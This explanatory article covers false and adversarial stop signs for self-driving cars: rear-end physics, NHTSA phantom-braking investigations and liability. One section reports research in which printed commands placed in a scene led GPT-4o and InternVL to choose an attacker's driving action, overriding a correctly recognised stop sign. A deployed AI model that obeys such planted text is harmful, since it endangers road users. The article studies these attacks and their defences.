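A model can describe a sign correctly and still give bad driving advice. *FIGhost* shows how LLaVA-1.5, an older vision-language model, responded to signs without the attacker's ink. The model described a blank white sign as blank, with no text or images, but then warned against disobeying "the left turn sign". It also correctly identified a 30 speed limit sign, then recommended a complete stop before the 30 zone. The researchers had tampered with this model during training, so these mistakes aren't good evidence of how often an untouched model would make them. But a car following such advice could stop unnecessarily even when the model had read the sign correctly.

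Partly hidden signs are harder to test fairly because the result depends on which part is hidden. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) covers 30 British signs either from the bottom up or with random blocks, leaving as little as 10% visible. Covering from the bottom leaves text near the top visible until only about 30% of the sign remains, while random blocks can hide it much earlier. The letters on an American stop sign fill roughly the middle third of its height, so snow halfway up the sign would cover the lower part of the word. The experiment measures how much of a genuine sign a model needs to see, but not how often it reports a false one.

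Reading the text doesn't help a model reject a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, because the word is correct. Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, recreated this situation in a driving simulator and asked GPT-4o whether anything in the scene was abnormal. It flagged only 12% of the billboard frames, compared with 62% of frames with an obviously strange object, such as a robot on the road. The researchers' own method, which compares each object with objects from ordinary drives, flagged 17% of the billboard frames but also 11% of normal ones.

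Even with GPT-4o's false-alarm rate of 3%, most alarms would be false, because normal scenes are far more common than misleading billboards. If a car sees 1,000 normal frames for every frame with such a billboard, it will get about 250 false alarms for each correct one. The test measured only whether the model flagged the scene, not whether a car would have braked. Newer models may do better, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the researchers think that more examples in the prompt or further training could improve the result.

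### When a model obeys the words alone

A model that reads signs may also follow written instructions that aren't road signs. Burbano and colleagues, from UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins, tested this with printed commands and presented the work in 2026 at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. They tested drones in simulators, driving with street photographs, and a small robotic car in a physical environment. They didn't test a production vehicle.

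The driving test used DriveLM, a method in which a model answers a series of questions about six camera views and then chooses an action. The researchers ran it on GPT-4o and on InternVL2.5-8B, a smaller model with public weights. An attack counted as successful if the model chose the attacker's action, such as driving on when it should have stopped. With GPT-4o, the commands succeeded in 81.8% of cases on the photographs used to design them. The table shows how often each model chose the attacker's action with and without a printed command, on new photographs and in the robotic car test.

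| Test | GPT-4o, no command | GPT-4o, command | InternVL, no command | InternVL, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New street photographs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, command on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, command to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The gap between the models is even larger than their success rates suggest. On new photographs, the command added about 80 percentage points for GPT-4o but only 18 for InternVL, which often chose the attacker's action even without the command. InternVL's results also varied by about 15 points in either direction, so the effect on it is fairly uncertain. The researchers attribute the gap to GPT-4o's better text recognition. If they are right, improving a model's reading could make this attack work better, but the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't confirm that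 explanation.

In the robotic car test, a second robot blocked the way, so the correct answer was to stop. GPT-4o's explanation included the obstacle and the danger of a collision, but the printed command still led it to answer that the car should go. The percentages come from the model's answers to photographs taken in different positions and lighting, so they aren't collision rates.

In one example, GPT-4o recommended stopping for a real stop sign, but it recommended turning left when the researchers added a printed command nearby. This is a single case, but it shows that other text in the scene can override a correctly recognised stop sign. The attacker's goals in the driving test also included making the car stop, so a printed command could in principle cause a phantom stop. The paper gives no separate success rate for that.

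Burbano and colleagues also tried an optimised patch without a command in their drone landing test. A patch covering 5.5% of the image raised the success rate only from 0% to 10%, although *PhysPatch* reached 38.4% on a related model with a much smaller patch. The tasks differ, and the attacker in *PhysPatch* has to know more, because each patch had to work on only one image rather than many. The printed commands kept most of their effect on unfamiliar images, which makes them the more realistic threat to a car that follows written instructions.

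### Why the word can't settle whether a sign applies

A classifier that accepts a wordless octagon as a stop sign relies too much on shape and colour, while relying too much on words can make a driving model obey a poster. The table shows that requiring the right shape, colour and words still isn't enough to prevent these mistakes.

| Object | Shape and colour of a stop sign | Tells the car to stop in words | Car must stop |
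|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign at a junction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop sign pictured on a billboard | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worn stop sign with no legible word | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blank red octagon outside a shop | Yes | No | No |
| Road worker's improvised sign | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poster put up by a stranger | No | Yes | No |

Each object marked "yes" in the last column is directly above one marked "no" that has the same appearance and wording. The car therefore can't tell them apart by reading the words better. The car has to judge where the object is, which traffic it faces and whether whoever put it there had the authority to direct traffic.

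On a public road, it is hard for a car to check who has the authority to give it instructions. Burbano and colleagues point out that a smart speaker can accept commands only from members of the household, but a car may have to obey a road worker it has never seen before. Filtering out all text would stop the printed commands, but the car would also miss the road worker's sign. They conclude that a driving model must decide whether an instruction fits the situation.

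A false command to go is easier to judge than a false command to stop. A separate collision check could keep the car from driving towards a pedestrian, whatever is written on a poster. But an empty road doesn't prove that a stop sign is false, so this kind of check wouldn't keep the car from stopping for a false one.

### Cars that already use such models

Some cars on sale in China use vision-language-action models, which also output driving behaviour. 42HOW's *Is DeepRoute IO 2.0 Redefining Autonomous Driving?* (2025) reports that the Li Auto i8 was already in mass production with one and the Xpeng P7 was soon to follow, while Huawei said it didn't use such models. Xpeng plans to deliver its second-generation system globally in 2027, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Xpeng and Volkswagen partner for VLA 2.0 autonomous driving system debut*.

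DeepRoute, a Chinese supplier of driving software, makes the clearest claim about reading signs. Just Auto reports that DeepRoute's system can recognise traffic signs and interpret text on the road in real time. ChinaEVHome's *DeepRoute IO 2.0 Debuts with VLA Model* (2025) says the company had agreements to put the system in five car models. These are the company's own claims and plans, not independent test results.

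None of these accounts describes how the cars handle stop signs. A car could use a language model to interpret unusual scenes or talk to the driver while still relying on an ordinary detector for stop signs. No production car is publicly known to use a language model to decide when to stop for a sign.

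## From a false stop to a rear-end collision

A phantom stop is dangerous mainly because the vehicle behind may hit the braking car. Whether it does depends on how hard the car brakes, how closely the other vehicle follows and how quickly its driver reacts. The type of false sign matters only if it changes how the car brakes, so the same calculation works for a shop logo, an optimised poster and a picture on a billboard.

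### Two stops at 50 km/h

Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) with a headway of one second, which puts 13.9 metres between them. The first car brakes for a false stop sign. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s², which is hard but within the grip of good tyres on a dry road. Counting from the moment the first car starts to brake, the second car needs

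$$v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2a_2}=20.8+16.1=36.9\text{ m}$$

to stop, where $t_r$ is the reaction time and $a_2$ the second car's deceleration. The room it has is the gap plus the first car's stopping distance,

$$v\,h+\frac{v^2}{2a_1},$$

where $h$ is the headway and $a_1$ the first car's deceleration.

If the first car also brakes at 6 m/s², the room is 13.9 + 16.1 = 30.0 metres, which is 6.9 metres too little. The second driver uses up 20.8 metres before touching the brake and has 9.13 metres left, so the speed at impact is

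$$\sqrt{13.89^2-2\times 6\times 9.13}\approx 9.1\text{ m/s},$$

or about 33 km/h. The first car has almost stopped by then.

If the first car brakes at 2 m/s² instead, it takes 48.2 metres to stop, which gives the second car 62.1 metres of room. The second car stops with 25 metres to spare. Its driver could brake as gently as 2.3 m/s² and still avoid a collision.

The threshold for a rear-end collision is a stopping distance of 23 metres for the first car, which corresponds to braking at 4.2 m/s². The first car has to stop before it reaches the false sign, so whether the cars collide depends on how far away the sign is when that car starts to brake.

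| Distance to the false sign | Braking of the first car | What happens to the second car |
|---|---|---|
| 48 m | 2.0 m/s² | Stops, never closer than 10 m |
| 30 m | 3.2 m/s² | Stops, never closer than 6 m |
| 23 m | 4.2 m/s² | Just stops |
| 20 m | 4.8 m/s² | Hits the first car at 22 km/h |
| 16 m | 6.0 m/s² | Hits the first car at 33 km/h |

The car therefore brakes harder the later the software recognises a false sign. Only seven metres separate a near miss from an impact at 33 km/h. A shop sign visible from far down the road gives the driver behind plenty of time to react, while a stop sign that flashes up on a billboard as the car approaches may give almost none. Many printed attacks work only at close range, which makes a phantom stop less likely but more violent when it happens.

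### Speed, lorries and wet roads

The braking needed to stop at a given point grows with the square of the speed. Stopping at a false sign 40 metres away requires 2.4 m/s² at 50 km/h and 4.7 m/s² at 70 km/h. At 70 km/h, a driver following one second behind can avoid a collision only if the car ahead brakes at no more than about 4.6 m/s², so the same sign now leads to a light collision. At 100 km/h, the car would need 9.6 m/s² and would probably pass the sign while still braking.

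Higher speed doesn't necessarily make the impact between the two cars harder. If both brake at 6 m/s² and the second starts 1.5 seconds later because of reaction time, it is 6 × 1.5 = 9 m/s (32 km/h) faster than the first while both are braking, whether they were travelling at 50 km/h or 100 km/h. But starting from 100 km/h, the first car is still moving at 17 km/h when the second hits it at 50 km/h, so both cars may go on to hit something else.

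A longer headway helps more than better brakes. With a headway of two seconds, the second car in the hard-braking example has 43.9 metres to stop in and needs 36.9. When both cars brake equally hard, the second stops in time at any speed if its headway is longer than its driver's reaction time.

A loaded lorry, or a car with worn tyres on a wet road, might manage only 4 m/s². The first car can then brake at no more than 3.1 m/s² without being hit, and the false sign has to be at least 31 metres away. (If the wet road also limits the first car to 4 m/s², the difference in speed at impact falls to 22 km/h, because the first car can't stop so abruptly either.)

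The lorry's weight also makes the collision worse for the car. If two cars of equal mass collide and move on together, the struck car's speed jumps by half the difference in their speeds, or about 16 km/h in the hard-braking example. If a 30-tonne lorry hits a 1.5-tonne car, the car's speed jumps by 95% of the difference. If the lorry brakes at 4 m/s² behind a car that brakes at 6 m/s², the jump is about 36 km/h.

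### What the Tesla and Honda investigations found

Evidence from the road comes mainly from NHTSA, the American regulator, which has investigated phantom braking in Tesla and Honda cars. Its investigations show what happens behind a car that brakes for no reason, though none of them is about stop signs.

| | Tesla Model 3 and Y | Honda CR-V and Accord | Honda Insight and Passport |
|---|---|---|---|
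| Cars covered | 695,000 | Nearly 3 million | About 295,000 |
| Complaints to NHTSA | 1,182 | 1,294 | 106 |
| Crashes alleged, all sources | 0 | 47 | 3 |
| Status | Closed in June 2026 | Engineering analysis since April 2024 | Engineering analysis since January 2025 |

When the Tesla investigation opened in February 2022, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) listed 354 complaints and no crashes. Many of the owners said they feared a rear-end crash on a freeway, according to WHYY's *Tesla faces another US investigation*. The closing report, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists about 25,900 incidents, including those from Tesla's own records, and no crashes or injuries.

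The complaints typically describe a car on a fast road losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The cars did not stop completely, and drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA concluded that the gap to the car behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision.

The braking formula supports this. At 65 mph, a headway of one second is a gap of 29 metres. If the car ahead loses 10 mph over three seconds, the mildest combination, a following driver with the same reaction time and brakes as before comes about 2 metres closer. If it loses 20 mph in one second, the most severe combination, the driver comes about 16 metres closer. A driver only half a second behind, with a gap of 14.5 metres, would then have hit the car. The result is therefore reassuring about short slowdowns, but much less so about phantom stops,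 in which the car brakes to a standstill in the road.

Reports of new incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) notes that Tesla had released software updates to address the problem in early 2022. The updates probably helped, but complaints had also risen and fallen with publicity, so the counts partly measure owners' attention. The regulator ordered no recall, but said that closing the case is not a finding that the cars have no safety defect.

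Honda's record is worse. Of the 1,294 complaints about the CR-V and Accord, 31 alleged a crash and 50 alleged an injury. Including Honda's own reports, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries. ABC News' *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* reports 112 injuries, perhaps because some incidents hurt more than one person. At the same crash rate, the Tesla complaints would have alleged about 28 crashes.

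The most likely reason for the difference is the type of braking. The Honda complaints concern automatic emergency braking, which brakes hard to avoid an imminent collision. The Tesla investigation covered cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and explicitly excluded emergency braking. This explanation fits the calculation, in which only hard braking leads to a collision, but it isn't proven, because the crashes are owners' allegations and the two companies' customers may differ in what they report.

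Honda told the regulator that some customers may not have understood the system's limits. Many owners said dealers couldn't reproduce the problem or had called it normal. In the smaller investigation, described in NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), Honda gave the same explanation and owners made the same complaints about dealers.

In July 2026, Honda offered a software update for some of these cars. The first notice to dealers, *Product Update* (Blank, 2026), attributed the update to "software programming issues" that may cause unexpected deceleration. A week later, the revised bulletin, American Honda's *Product Update* (2026), said the update was meant to improve the driver's experience by changing when, or how strongly, the car slows down. Honda calls this a product update, not a recall. An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA can seek a recall, and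 both Honda investigations still appear to be open.

### The Bay Bridge crash

The best-known crash linked to phantom braking happened on the San Francisco Bay Bridge on 24 November 2022. Surveillance footage obtained by The Intercept (2023) shows a Tesla Model S moving into the far-left lane and braking abruptly. Eight vehicles crashed, and nine people were hurt, including a two-year-old. The driver told police that he was using Full Self-Driving and that it had malfunctioned, according to the police report cited by Claims Journal (2022).

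Accounts of the braking differ. Jalopnik's *Tesla In Full-Self Driving Mode Caused 8 Car Pile-Up On Bay Bridge* (2022) cites the police report, according to which the car slowed from about 55 mph to about 20 mph. McFarland's *Tesla-induced pileup involved driver-assist tech, government data reveals* cites federal data that list the car's speed as 7 mph at the time of the crash. Both the 20 mph and 7 mph figures could be right if they refer to different moments.

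The same data show that the car's driver-assistance software was on at some point within 30 seconds of the crash. This supports part of the driver's account, but a car at 55 mph covers more than 700 metres in 30 seconds, so the data don't establish that the software was in control when the car braked, or why it would have braked. Notebookcheck's *Government investigation finds Tesla FSD was indeed engaged during the Bay Bridge* goes further than the data by presenting the driver's claim as confirmed.

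Notebookcheck also mentions a theory that the car mistook a new warning light at the tunnel entrance for a traffic light, which would be similar to seeing a false stop sign. But reporters couldn't reproduce the error at the same place, and the theory remains a guess. Nothing published about the crash suggests that a stop sign was involved.

The lane change may have mattered as much as the braking, because a car that moves into a lane shortens the next driver's gap. If the Tesla had pulled in half a second ahead of another car at 55 mph and braked at 4 m/s², the driver behind would have had a gap of 12.3 metres and needed 13.5 to avoid a collision. With a full second, the gap would have been almost 25 metres. In a pile-up, later drivers have even less room to stop, because a car that hits something stops in a shorter distance than it would by braking alone.

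This crash also doesn't contradict the zero in NHTSA's Tesla table, because that investigation covered the Model 3 and Model Y, and the car on the bridge was a Model S.

### Automated cars struck from behind

Rear-end impacts have long been the most common type of crash in the reports companies file in California on their automated test cars. In early counts, they made up around 60% of crashes, and usually another driver had hit the automated car. People sometimes take this as evidence that automated cars brake too much.

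A high share of rear-end impacts doesn't by itself show that automated cars brake differently from ordinary cars. Suppose ordinary cars have 100 crashes over some distance, and in 30 of them another driver hits the car from behind. If automated cars brake the same way but avoid 50 of the other 70 crashes, they have 50 crashes over the same distance, and the 30 rear-end impacts make up 60% of them.

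To tell needless braking from an ordinary stop, an investigator needs to know what the car did in the seconds before the impact and why. A car that brakes hard on an open road, unlike one waiting at a red light, hasn't given the driver behind a fair chance to stop. Many crash counts don't separate these two kinds of stop, and some don't even separate cars that hit something from cars that were hit by another driver. An example is the total of 273 crashes in one year that The Intercept cites for Teslas using driver assistance.

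No crash is publicly known to have been caused by a false stop sign, accidental or deliberate. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a police report would normally record that the car braked, but not which label its software had given to an object by the road. The driver may not know either, and is unlikely after a crash to do what Weedman did and keep driving past the same spot to find out.

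### Brakes in the car behind

Automatic emergency braking in the following car shortens the reaction time. If the second car in the first example starts braking after half a second instead of 1.5 seconds, it needs only 23 of the 30 metres available. Real systems often wait longer, because braking whenever the gap shrinks would itself cause phantom braking. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, has found that cars with the technology run into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without it.

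Infostart, a Hungarian news outlet, describes a car that braked to a standstill for no visible reason in an inner lane near a European motorway tunnel, probably because of phantom braking. The driver behind was newly licensed but keeping a normal distance, and the following car's emergency braking and other assistance systems prevented a collision.

The car behind one that brakes for a false stop sign may not have automatic emergency braking, because older cars will remain on the road for many years after the system becomes mandatory in new ones. The European Union has required it in new passenger cars since 7 July 2024, and since July 2026 the systems must also detect pedestrians and cyclists. In the United States, most new vehicles already had it by the spring of 2024 under a voluntary industry programme, according to ABC News. NHTSA issued a binding rule that spring, which in its original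 form applies to new cars and light trucks from September 2029.

VERN, a Dutch association of professional drivers, advises drivers to switch such systems off temporarily in crowded or chaotic traffic, because sudden automatic braking can cause accidents. The Honda complaints show that this worry has some basis. But drivers have the least time to react in close traffic, so following this advice could easily cause more collisions than it prevents.

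### Gentler braking and driver override

A carmaker could also limit how hard a car brakes for a sign alone and keep full braking for obstacles. A limit of 3 m/s² would prevent a rear-end collision in all the 50 km/h examples with a one-second headway, including the one with a lorry. But the car would overrun some real stop signs. If it was travelling at 50 km/h and recognised a real sign only 20 metres away, it would pass the sign at about 31 km/h, possibly into crossing traffic.

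The limit therefore makes the most sense when the evidence for the sign is weak. A car could brake gently when it first detects a sign, then harder once the sign's wording or the junction's layout confirms it. It could also require stronger evidence when another vehicle is close behind, because a false stop is more dangerous then.

Many of the Tesla owners successfully overrode the braking, but a driver has to do this quickly. If the first car brakes at 6 m/s² from 50 km/h and its driver cancels the braking after 1.5 seconds, the car has already slowed to 18 km/h. If it then holds that speed, the car behind misses it by less than half a metre. If the first driver takes two seconds to cancel the braking, the cars collide. With braking at 2 m/s², the first car would have lost only 11 km/h after 1.5 seconds.

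A false stop may be harder to cancel than the braking in those complaints, because a brief press on the accelerator has no effect while a Tesla is stopping for a stop sign.

### Who is liable

Courts and insurers usually hold the driver behind liable for a rear-end collision, because drivers must keep enough distance to stop if the car ahead brakes. The driver can normally challenge this presumption. If the car ahead stopped on an open road for no reason, the driver behind has a good argument, and the blame may be shared. German traffic law, for example, forbids drivers to brake hard without a compelling reason.

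The driver of the braking car can't easily pass that blame on to the software. A driver using a Level 2 system remains responsible for supervising it, and a manual that warns of false stops makes it harder for the driver to claim surprise. With a driverless taxi, a claim would instead go to the company that operates the car or to the maker of its software.

Someone suing a carmaker has to prove more than that the system made a mistake. In a class action over phantom braking in 2017–2019 CR-Vs and 2018–2020 Accords, Honda argued that a braking system can be imperfect without being legally defective, and that its manuals listed the system's limitations. The jury sided with Honda, as CarComplaints.com reported in *Honda Wins Phantom Braking Lawsuit Trial*. The software update that Honda announced in July 2026 covers the same models and years. A maker can improve a product that was never legally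 defective, so the update doesn't show that the jury was wrong. The case concerned owners in certain states, so it doesn't settle what a person injured in a crash could claim.

Anyone who deliberately places a fake sign is clearly at fault too, and could be liable for the damage and face criminal charges. The charges would be more serious if they meant to cause a crash. Many American states also forbid unauthorised roadside signs that imitate official ones, so an attacker may have broken the law before any car reacts.

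This doesn't automatically free the others from liability. The driver behind still had a duty to keep a safe distance. A carmaker could argue that a criminal act caused the crash, but that argument gets weaker the more foreseeable the act was, and researchers have been publishing attacks of this kind since 2018. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under the directive, someone else's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce a maker's liability for a defect. An injured person would still have to show that the car was defective, for example because it braked too hard for a sign it had barely detected.

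In practice, it may be hard to prove that there was an attack. Police can find a poster that is still on the wall, but a picture shown on a billboard for half a second leaves nothing at the scene, so the evidence would have to come from the billboard's records or the car's stored video. Without either, the crash would look like an ordinary rear-end collision in which one driver braked and the next was following too closely.
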